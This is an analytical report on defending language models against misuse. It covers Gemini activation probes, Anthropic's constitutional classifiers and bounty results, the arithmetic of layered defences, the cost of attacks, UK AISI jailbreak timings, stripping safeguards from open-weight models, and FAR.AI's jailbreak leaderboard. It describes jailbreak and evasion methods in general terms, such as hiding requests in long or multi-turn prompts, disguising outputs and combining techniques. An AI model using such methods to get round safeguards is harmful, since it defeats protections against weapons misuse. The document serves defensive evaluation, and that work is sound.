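The most detailed public figures on activation monitoring in computer security come from Google. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They applied the probes only to users' inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model in Google's Gemini family. They deliberately tested the probes on data that differed from the training data, because real traffic would differ too.

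Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens, and a probe that averages its score over the whole prompt can miss one harmful request in a large amount of harmless code. The simplest averaging probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues reduced this to 3% with a design that scores ten-token stretches and reports the highest score. They could have trained an older design on long prompts instead, but that made training about 22 times as expensive.

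The table compares that probe with a full language model, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to do the same job.

| Test | Probe | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short, undisguised attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
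| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did this at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues then combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of requests to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind on Gemini.

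These results support what Gleave says about computer security, because both monitors flagged many harmless security questions and still missed a substantial share of real attacks. The results fit his claim about long exchanges less well, because the probe missed a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns. The probe checked only the user's messages, though, and a monitor that also read Gemini's answers might have done better. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

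### Anthropic's classifiers

The strongest evidence for defenders comes from work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues began with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution. It might allow questions about common medicines but forbid questions about how to purify a restricted chemical. They had a language model without safety training write thousands of questions and answers about both permitted and forbidden subjects. They then translated and reworded these examples, rewrote some as known types of jailbreak, and had a model invent further attacks. They trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, adding harmless text so that the classifiers would learn what not to block. When a new danger appears, a developer can add it to the list and generate new examples.

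Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them took an active part over two months. It estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a likely range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, although nine contained answers to more than six. Many of the better attempts worked by fooling the grader. People reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got an answer so long that it happened to mention enough of the right things.

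But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any company to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted subjects. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

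The 0.38 figure is for a version that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider list of subjects that the red team had attacked, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 10,000 jailbreaks were also a fixed test set, with the usual weaknesses of such sets, though some used techniques absent from the classifiers' training.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a system into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Then four participants did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to it. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

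*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded when further tests exposed two kinds of weakness in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless text, so that the input classifier missed it, or get the model to disguise its answer, so that the output classifier didn't recognise it as harmful. The researchers therefore built a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they put a less compute-intensive check in front of it. In the final design, a probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block the exchange. The probe can be highly sensitive because a false alarm at that stage only sends the exchange to the separate classifier.

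Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the guarded model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Computation (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
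| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the safeguard adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model, down from nearly a quarter a year earlier. The 1% figure may be the most important number in the paper, since developers are much more likely to use a defence that adds little computation.

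The security gain is less certain than the saving. At the older design's rate of high-risk jailbreaks, testers would have expected to find 3.7 in 198,000 queries against the final design, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. They found eight in 993,000 queries against the three newer designs combined, less than half the older rate, which is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. The comparison is rough because the tests involved different protected models and, in some cases, different questions and prizes.

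Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper to 0.05% with the new system. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the drop must have come from changes other than the new design. Even so, most customers would never notice a rate of one refusal in 2,000 requests.

Disguising an attack can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard but harmless science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. That fits Gleave's argument that an attacker needs a disguise that leaves the model useful. But Gleave advises developers not to count on this loss of ability, because later research at Anthropic found almost none in some newer models.

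### The arithmetic of layers

Layers are attractive because their misses multiply. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and a miss by one says nothing about the others, then an attack gets past all three with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Unfortunately, layers often miss the same attacks. Suppose that 5% of attacks beat all three at once and that each layer still misses 10% overall. Each must then miss another 5 attacks out of the remaining 95 in every hundred. If those extra misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets through is

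$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.0501$$

or 5.0%. A developer who tested each layer separately would get the same scores in both cases, yet one system lets through fifty times as many attacks as the other. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would leave the figure at 5.0%. A fourth that also missed 10%, but had nothing in common with the rest, would cut it to 0.5%.

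Even 5.0% flatters the defence, since an attacker who finds the shared weakness will use it every time.

Layers that share training data are likely to share weaknesses. If a developer trains two classifiers on the same generated examples, and none of the examples resembles a certain attack, neither classifier has been trained to detect it. Two classifiers built from the same language model may also misclassify the same disguised requests. Probes can share weaknesses with the model they protect because they depend on its activations. Gleave warns that an attack that makes a harmful request look harmless in those activations could defeat both the refusal training and the probe.

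Cunningham and colleagues found more encouraging results. On about 7,000 exchanges collected from human red-teamers, their probe's scores matched a separate classifier's scores less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining a probe with a small classifier also blocked more attacks than a pair of classifiers that used more compute. So the probe was detecting something different from the classifiers, even though its training examples came from the same source.

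This doesn't really answer Gleave's worry, which is about the overlap between a probe and the model's own refusals. Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between a probe and an outside classifier. They also used a fixed set of exchanges, whereas an attacker who adapted to the combined system would look for attacks that beat both parts.

To measure the effect of each added layer, Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from the attacks on their prototype and ran them against different versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% of the time on one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training made little difference to these attacks, but the prompts came from people who were trying to get past it, and it probably does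 much better against casual users.

Gleave expects any well-made layer to catch perhaps 80% of attacks, with smaller gains from each additional layer. He would rather have two layers that his team finds hard to beat than many weak ones. He is nervous about any system with only one good layer, since a single new idea could defeat it.

### Broken layers and the defenders' reply

Red teams have kept breaking layered systems. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), including Gleave, built layered safeguards like those that AI companies use and got through them. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that its fully automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, had produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5.

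Red-teamers in Anthropic's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to the version of the safeguard that backs a lightweight classifier with a stronger one, and none found a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The absence of a universal jailbreak in a large paid programme is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The same doubt applies to the final design, which faced about a third as many queries.

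Defenders reply that they never promised an unbreakable system. They argue that if only a few experts can break it after weeks of work, most people who might want help with a weapon will fail. They also say that these tests leave out much of what a company can do once it notices an attack. Anthropic did not update its classifiers during the public challenge, so participants had a week to study the same system. An automatic grader also showed them when an answer was detailed enough to count, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory.

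Anthropic says that in normal service it could watch for people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and retrain the classifiers against the attacks those people had found. Gleave compares a jailbreak to a secret software flaw, which a criminal can exploit quietly for a while but will lose by using it too widely. UK AISI's work on attacks partly supports this argument. Its attack is hard to stop in any single exchange, but the search for a jailbreak sets off many flags, so the institute recommends looking for patterns across many exchanges.

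That shifts much of the burden onto account review, which Gleave considers too undeveloped to offer much assurance. Besides opening more accounts, an attacker can buy access through a reseller that doesn't tell the developer who its customers are. Gleave suggests a minimum deposit of, say, $500, which the user would forfeit if banned. The attacker with seven accounts in the earlier example would then risk up to $3,500 for his 21 tries, which might deter an amateur but not a government. Gleave would also like resellers to pass on a consistent label for each customer, without a name, so that developers could build a record of whom to trust. These measures require competing companies to cooperate, though they don't require a scientific breakthrough. They work best against an attacker who is still searching for a jailbreak. Once he has one that works, he can use it sparingly from a new account,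 which may raise very few flags.

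## The case that what matters is the cost of an attack

Other researchers accept that a determined attacker can break any safeguard, but think this matters little. On their view, a safeguard succeeds if breaking it takes more resources than attackers will commit. Makers of safes have long accepted the same limit. A safe rated TL-30 has kept out skilled testers with power tools for thirty minutes of working time, but isn't expected to hold for a week. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, has published a proof that some prompt will defeat any finite set of guardrails. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he still wants developers to keep strengthening them until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

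### The break-even rule

An attacker who cares only about gain keeps going as long as

$$p \times V > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the next hour produces a working jailbreak, *V* is what the jailbreak would be worth to the attacker, and *c* is the cost of that hour, including the risk of losing an account. What he has already spent is not part of the calculation.

Suppose a fraudster's scheme would bring in $40,000 if it worked. It has a 10% chance of working without AI and a 15% chance with a jailbroken model, so a jailbreak is worth 5% of $40,000, or $2,000, to him. He values his time at $50 an hour and has a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak in each hour he spends looking. The next hour is therefore worth $100 to him, which is more than $50, so he keeps looking. If a better classifier cuts his hourly chance to 1%, the hour is worth only $20 and he stops.

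He could also compare *V* with *c*/*p*, which is the average cost of finding a jailbreak if his chance is the same every hour. The better classifier raises that cost from $1,000 to $5,000, which is more than the $2,000 prize, so he has no reason to look for the jailbreak even though it still exists. Bans and forfeited deposits would have a similar effect by raising *c*, and a developer who closes jailbreaks quickly lowers *V*.

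In practice the attacker has to guess *p*, and every failure should lower his guess. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the system is weak, with a 10% chance of success in each hour, or that he can't break it at all. That again gives him a 5% chance in the first hour. By the rule, he should give up after eleven failed hours. If the system is weak, he still has a 31% chance of failing for all eleven hours and giving up. If he had started out 90% sure that he couldn't break the system, he would never have tried, so a developer also gains from a reputation for strength.

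The rule covers only the next hour, which makes it too simple for a skilled attacker, who may learn from each failure and reasonably accept several unprofitable hours to improve his chances later. It also leaves out the limit in Vassilev's phrase, which is what the attacker can afford. A fraudster will usually stop when the work no longer pays, but a fanatic who would give anything to succeed stops only when he runs out of money, time or skill.

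### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurements of an attack's cost come from UK AISI. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing with most of the leading AI companies, Xander Davies measured cost by the time his team of experts needed to find a universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
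| One model, other harms against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives more detail on the first pair of models. Experts testing for biological misuse broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the forbidden information they draw out is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. A test that recorded only whether a system broke would have given both models the same score, despite a fortyfold difference in the effort needed to break them.

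The second row shows why it is hard to quote a single cost for attacking a model. A company can spend heavily on safeguards for biology while attackers can still break the model on other topics in ten minutes. Davies thinks this is one reason outsiders find the subject confusing, since a company can truthfully report that a model is hard to break on the same day that people online break it on another topic.

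The report covers models released up to October 2025, and UK AISI had not announced a second edition by late October 2026. Gleave more recently estimated that an expert needs weeks to break the best-protected models. This suggests that the effort required has kept rising, although his team and UK AISI's may not be counting the same work.

### What an expert hour measures

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and luck is one reason it is rough. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break, and the team has the same chance of success in every minute it works. The slower search will take at least ten times as long as the faster one in about 18% of cases, and at least forty times as long in about 5%. If each of Davies's figures comes from one search, the difference between the first two models is probably real, but the tenfold difference between companies is much less secure.

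These times also come from unusually skilled attackers. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. The seven hours exclude its experts' years of practice and the work that went into tools from earlier tests. According to Davies, his team has responded to each improvement in the defences with more sophisticated attacks, so its times probably understate how much harder the newer models would be for an attacker whose skills had stayed the same.

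UK AISI's access also differs from an ordinary attacker's, because it sometimes tests a model before release or with different safeguards from those the public will encounter. An ordinary attacker might lose several accounts before finding a jailbreak, and a count of expert hours alone leaves out those losses.

Seven hours is also not very long, and the fortyfold improvement looks large mainly because the starting point was ten minutes. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the harder model would cost $700 to break. That might deter a casual attacker, but hardly anyone with a serious plan and the right skills.

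Measuring an attack by the time or money it takes also leaves out what the attacker gets from it. UK AISI warns that its tests measure whether a model complies, and that compliance may not show that the answers are correct or that a novice could use them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has since published a first common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the method covers safeguards in cybersecurity.

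### The cheapest adequate route

An attacker doesn't have to break the best-defended model. If *R* is the set of routes that would give him enough help and *C*(*r*) is the cost of route *r*, he pays

$$\min_{r \in R} C(r)$$

A developer who raises the cost of breaking its own model from $5,000 to $50,000 achieves nothing against an attacker who can get adequate help elsewhere for $300. The $300 figure is realistic, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) found that two of four leading commercial models broke for less than that, while the other two held.

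Attackers can sometimes get help from a model without a jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, tested 134 models with 627 requests that an attack planner might make. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. The models were usually less compliant than those totals suggest. People who claimed to be safety researchers got usable answers 16.9% of the time, and self-declared terrorists got them just under 2% of the time. But an attacker can ask several models and needs only one to answer. Tech Against Terrorism is seeking government support for tests like these, which is a reason to want another group to repeat them.

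How much this matters depends on what counts as adequate. Suppose the fraudster can use a free, unprotected model that raises his chance of success from 10% to 14%. The best model would add only one more point, worth $400. With a 5% chance of a jailbreak in each hour, an hour spent attacking the best model is now worth $20, so he doesn't attack it. Its developer sees no attack and may conclude that the safeguard has worked, but the fraud still goes ahead, with a 14% chance of success instead of 15%.

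A safeguard on the best model can therefore deny attackers only the advantage that model has over the next-best help. That advantage can be large when the next-best help is the internet alone. UK AISI asked people without expertise to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

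The margin over open-weight models is narrower and doesn't last. UK AISI's report put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, depending on the test. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that two recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

UK AISI, like Gleave, thinks a delay is worth having. Strong safeguards on the most capable systems create what some people call an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but most attackers can't yet use it easily.

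Even when a developer withholds a model altogether, attackers may still find substitutes. Some developers of specialised biological tools publish only part of their methods, partly to limit misuse. UK AISI has started to test whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from what is public (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). If they can, obtaining a withheld tool takes at most the money and effort needed to rebuild it.

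### One discovery, many users

The break-even rule also assumes that the attacker pays the whole cost of finding the jailbreak. If a universal jailbreak costs $5,000 to find and 500 people use it, each person's share is $10. The finder may not charge the others anything, since people often publish jailbreaks for fun or reputation.

UK AISI's first comparison partly measures this effect. The jailbreak that took ten minutes used an attack that someone else had already published. If someone published the one that took seven hours, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes, until the developer blocked it.

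Organised groups can also teach their members to jailbreak models. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Cambridge researchers had found Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, using language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, with members of different cells training one another in jailbreaking. These members don't need to be experts, so the time a novice would need alone is a poor guide to what such a group can do.

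Gleave warns that wide use can also get a jailbreak patched sooner. If the developer patches the $5,000 jailbreak after 20 people have used it, the cost is $250 per person.

### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, the developer loses most of the ways to make an attack take more effort or money. The user can leave out any separate classifier and remove trained refusals with a little further training. Nobody can ban users for failed attempts or patch the copies on their computers. Once one person has removed a model's safeguards, they can upload the result, and everyone else needs only to download it and have the hardware to run it.

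FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight release. RAND, a US research institute, tested several and found their abilities close to those of the best closed models. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 models whose safeguards had already been removed, and all of them failed. The organisation wants hosting companies to keep such models out of search results and verify the identity of anyone who downloads them, which would make attacks slightly harder.

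Safeguards on open models still help an honest user whose agent reads a malicious web page, because that user doesn't want to remove them. When the user is the attacker, a safeguard has to survive tampering, and filtering the training data is the most promising way to achieve this. During pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns from an enormous collection of text or other data. If the developer removes the dangerous material beforehand, the model never learns it, so a jailbreak can't extract it.

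Filtering training data makes tampering more expensive. Attackers can undo refusal training or training meant to make a model forget with a few hundred steps of further training. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, restoring the lost ability took up to 10,000 steps. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that those steps would cost less than $100.

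Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins by predicting hidden parts of them. They trained versions from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with data on viral proteins and with that data filtered out. One test measured how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. Scores on other proteins improved almost equally with and without filtering. The filter therefore selectively limited performance on viral proteins, and it had a greater effect in larger models.

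The protection was uneven, though. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened the predictions about mutations.

They then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even the largest model regained its general ability to predict viral proteins for between $47 and $79 of computing time, and it became only slightly worse at predicting other proteins. The computation needed rose by between 30 and 80 times as the models grew twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued, another twentyfold increase in size would raise the cost to a few thousand dollars, which is still a small sum for a serious group. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely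 release a model's weights. These results weaken that argument considerably.

The dollar figures cover only the computing, for an attacker who already has the missing data and knows how to train a model. Protein sequences are in public databases, but a good collection of texts on a weapon may be much harder to assemble, and a person who could assemble it may not need the model's help. Filtering probably works best where the knowledge is rare and has few harmless uses. It is poorly suited to computer security, where attack and repair need the same skills. A filtered model may also be able to use dangerous documents that its user supplies.

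OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but the practice is not yet standard. Gleave says this is because developers hate to touch the most expensive stage of training. Developers could instead confine the dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training and delete those parameters before release. They could then keep a complete version for trusted users, which filtering doesn't allow.

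### When one success is too many

A safeguard that deters 99% of attackers would be a great success against fraud, but it could still leave a serious risk of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with such an attack, and each has a 1% chance of carrying it out with that help. Without a safeguard, at least one attack is almost certain. If the safeguard deters 990 of them, the chance of at least one attack is still about 10%. The ten who remain are likely to be the most committed or best equipped, so their chances may be higher than 1%.

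The value in the break-even rule is what the attacker gains, which may have no relation to the damage he does. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to break will stop someone who hopes to make $2,000, but it may not stop someone who has $10,000 and hopes to kill thousands of people.

But a jailbreak is only an early step towards such an attack. Guerra points out that the attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. RAND therefore recommends adding obstacles throughout this process, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse and a rapid response. If these obstacles stopped nine in ten of the attacks that the ten remaining people would otherwise carry out, the chance of at least one attack would fall from about 10% to about 1%.

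## What a red-team test can show

Every estimate of the resources an attack requires comes from a test, as does most of the evidence on whether safeguards hold. But testers measure success differently, and a safeguard can do well on one measure and badly on another. To interpret a claim that a model resisted 98% of attacks, a reader also needs to know how many tries each attacker had, whether a successful attack worked again on the next request, and who judged the answers.

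### Four scores for one safeguard

Attack success rate is measured either per attempt or within *k* attempts at each request. The share of a domain unlocked is the portion of harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry, that one reusable attack gets answered. Testers use it to decide whether a jailbreak is universal. Cost to break is the resources the attacker uses before finding a good enough attack.

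Three hypothetical models show how far these scores can diverge. Each receives 100 harmful requests. Model A has a 2% chance of answering any request on each try. Model B always answers five of the requests and never answers the other 95. Model C refuses every request unless the attacker finds a template that works. One in every 1,000 templates he might try does, and with it the model answers 90% of the requests.

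| Model | Success per attempt | Requests answered within 100 attempts each | Share that the best single attack unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 87% | About 2% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 0.09% | About 9% | 90% |

Each model does worst on one of the three scores. If a try costs ten cents, an answer from A costs $5 on average. B answers five questions for ten cents each and never answers the rest, however much an attacker spends. C costs about $111 to break, but anyone with the resulting template can then get answers to nine-tenths of the domain for ten cents a question. A developer who reported only success per attempt would make C look the safest.

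Real results show a similar gap between the first two scores. In December 2026, the red-teaming company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about biological weapons, this was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so these counts are only a rough guide.

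iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often at least one of 15 prompt injection attacks succeeded against each model. The rate ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attack had an independent 17% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 94% of the time. Two charts could therefore accurately show attack success rates of 17% and 94% for the same model.

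Success per attempt also depends on who is attacking. Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages and broke a safeguard with 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded, with an average of about 133 breaks each. The 2.8% is therefore not the success rate of the typical participant, who never broke a safeguard, or of the participants who did.

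### Fifteen rounds against one

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much the attack success rate changes when the attacker has more than one round. They had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each reply and could change its approach in the next round. With the same scenarios, models and scoring, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded when only the first round counted, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded when the attacker had 15 rounds.

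Adaptation may not explain all of this large difference. If an attack works 1% of the time, 15 independent tries would produce at least one success in 14% of cases. To separate the effect of adaptation from that of repeated tries, researchers would have to compare these attackers with others who had 15 rounds but saw no replies. The defending models also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't detect repeated attempts by the same person, as a company that reviews accounts could.

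The overall loss rates hid large differences between models on individual scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.3% of its contests and GPT-5.4 lost 11.1%, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. But in one scenario, attackers beat Opus in nine of fifteen contests (60%) and GPT-5.4 in only one of fifteen (7%). With so few contests these rates are imprecise, though chance does not easily explain so wide a gap. The models' rankings agreed only weakly across scenarios (0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement). An attacker who cares about one task should therefore compare the models on that task, because the overall ranking may lead him to the wrong one.

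The choice of attacker mattered too. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them did alone. A company that tests with a single automated attacker, even a very good one, could miss more than half of what a small group would find.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI has made the most ambitious public attempt to estimate the price of breaking commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because companies tend to block the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

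They aimed these 1,500 attacks at 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions chosen to have almost no innocent use, and outside experts reviewed them. The other half stated a harmful purpose.

Trying every attack on every request would have taken more than two million queries for four models, so the team dropped weak attacks early. An attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others, and finally on 54 (75%) of the domain's 72 requests. Only attacks that passed this last test counted as universal.

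A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how many harmful details from a prepared list it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three checks.

The table gives the results for July 2026. An attack appears in the counts if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost per random find |
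|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

All four models had looked fairly safe without a jailbreak. The team put each of the 360 requests to every model ten times in plain words and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies passed the checks. Grok answered 15 requests, Gemini and Sol one each, and Fable none. Many people first try out a safeguard with plain requests, but that test would hardly have distinguished Gemini from Sol.

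On Grok, 77% of expert-built attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to particular models. The results of random and expert-built attacks agreed closely on which models and domains were weakest, so random testing appears to be good at ranking models but poor at predicting how badly they would do against a skilled person. Both kinds of attack were built from the same 67 techniques, so the ranking might not hold for attacks that use other techniques.

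An overall count can also obscure an improvement in one domain. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3, the previous version, but none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model was at least as weak as the old one. Davies's team at UK AISI had seen the same unevenness between biology and other topics.

### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 for Grok is the amount the team spent on random attacks against the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent roughly $3,700 in total. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and finding ten trivial variations of one idea lowers this average without making the idea itself easier to find. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend to find the first jailbreak.

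Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order. He tries each on eight requests, throws it away if it works on fewer than four, and otherwise tests it on more, up to 103 in all. The figure of 103 is the smallest sample that can reliably tell an attack with a true success rate of 85% from one at 75%. He stops at the first attack that passes. His expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[\,8 + s\,(103 - 8)\,\right] \times \frac{N}{W} \times R$$

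Here *c* is the price of one query and *s* is the average chance that an attack survives the first eight requests, so the bracket gives the average number of queries spent on each attack. *N* is the number of attacks in the pool. *W* is the sum of every attack's chance of passing both stages, so *N*/*W* is roughly how many attacks he must try. *R* is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and grows as they become more alike.

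Suppose a query costs five cents, 10% of attacks survive the first stage, and 20 in 1,000 would pass both stages. The attacker tries 50 attacks, using an average of 17.5 queries on each. If the successful attacks overlap enough to make *R* equal to 1.5, his expected cost is about $66.

By this calculation, the first universal jailbreak would cost between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. Random search found none for either model in biology. If the attacker skips the quick first stage, the same jailbreaks would cost from $719 to $6,200. The order of the models stays the same under every setting the team tried, but the dollar amounts depend heavily on how clever the team assumes the attacker is.

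FAR.AI's public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is less precise than the full report. It puts the price of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, while the full report estimates $206 for a first jailbreak. The lower figure is presumably another average over everything the team found. The announcement also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain tested. That can't be right, because neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

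Both figures leave out some costs an attacker would face outside a laboratory. FAR.AI already had the tools and counted only the price of queries. An attacker would have to build similar tools and replace any accounts lost to bans. FAR.AI therefore treats its dollar figures as a measure of relative difficulty, not a market price.

### What zero successes rule out

When no attack works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead assumes the highest success rate that its results would plausibly allow. If a share *r* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

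$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a run of 1,000 failures would have been less than 5% likely. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, because with 95% confidence the bound is always close to 3 divided by the number of tries.

At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need to try about 334 combinations on average to find one that worked. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost $14,200 and says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. This claim is slightly too strong, because the calculation sets a lower bound on the average cost, not on what every attacker would spend. If the rate were exactly 0.3%, half of attackers would succeed within 231 combinations, spending at most about $9,800, and one in ten would spend no more than about $1,500.

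The bound is $14,200 for every model and domain where the test found no jailbreak, whether or not the attacker skips the quick first stage. Under the formula it should vary, because companies charge different prices and the first stage saves queries. It is better to read the bound as a common ceiling on what the test could detect than as an estimate specific to Fable or Sol.

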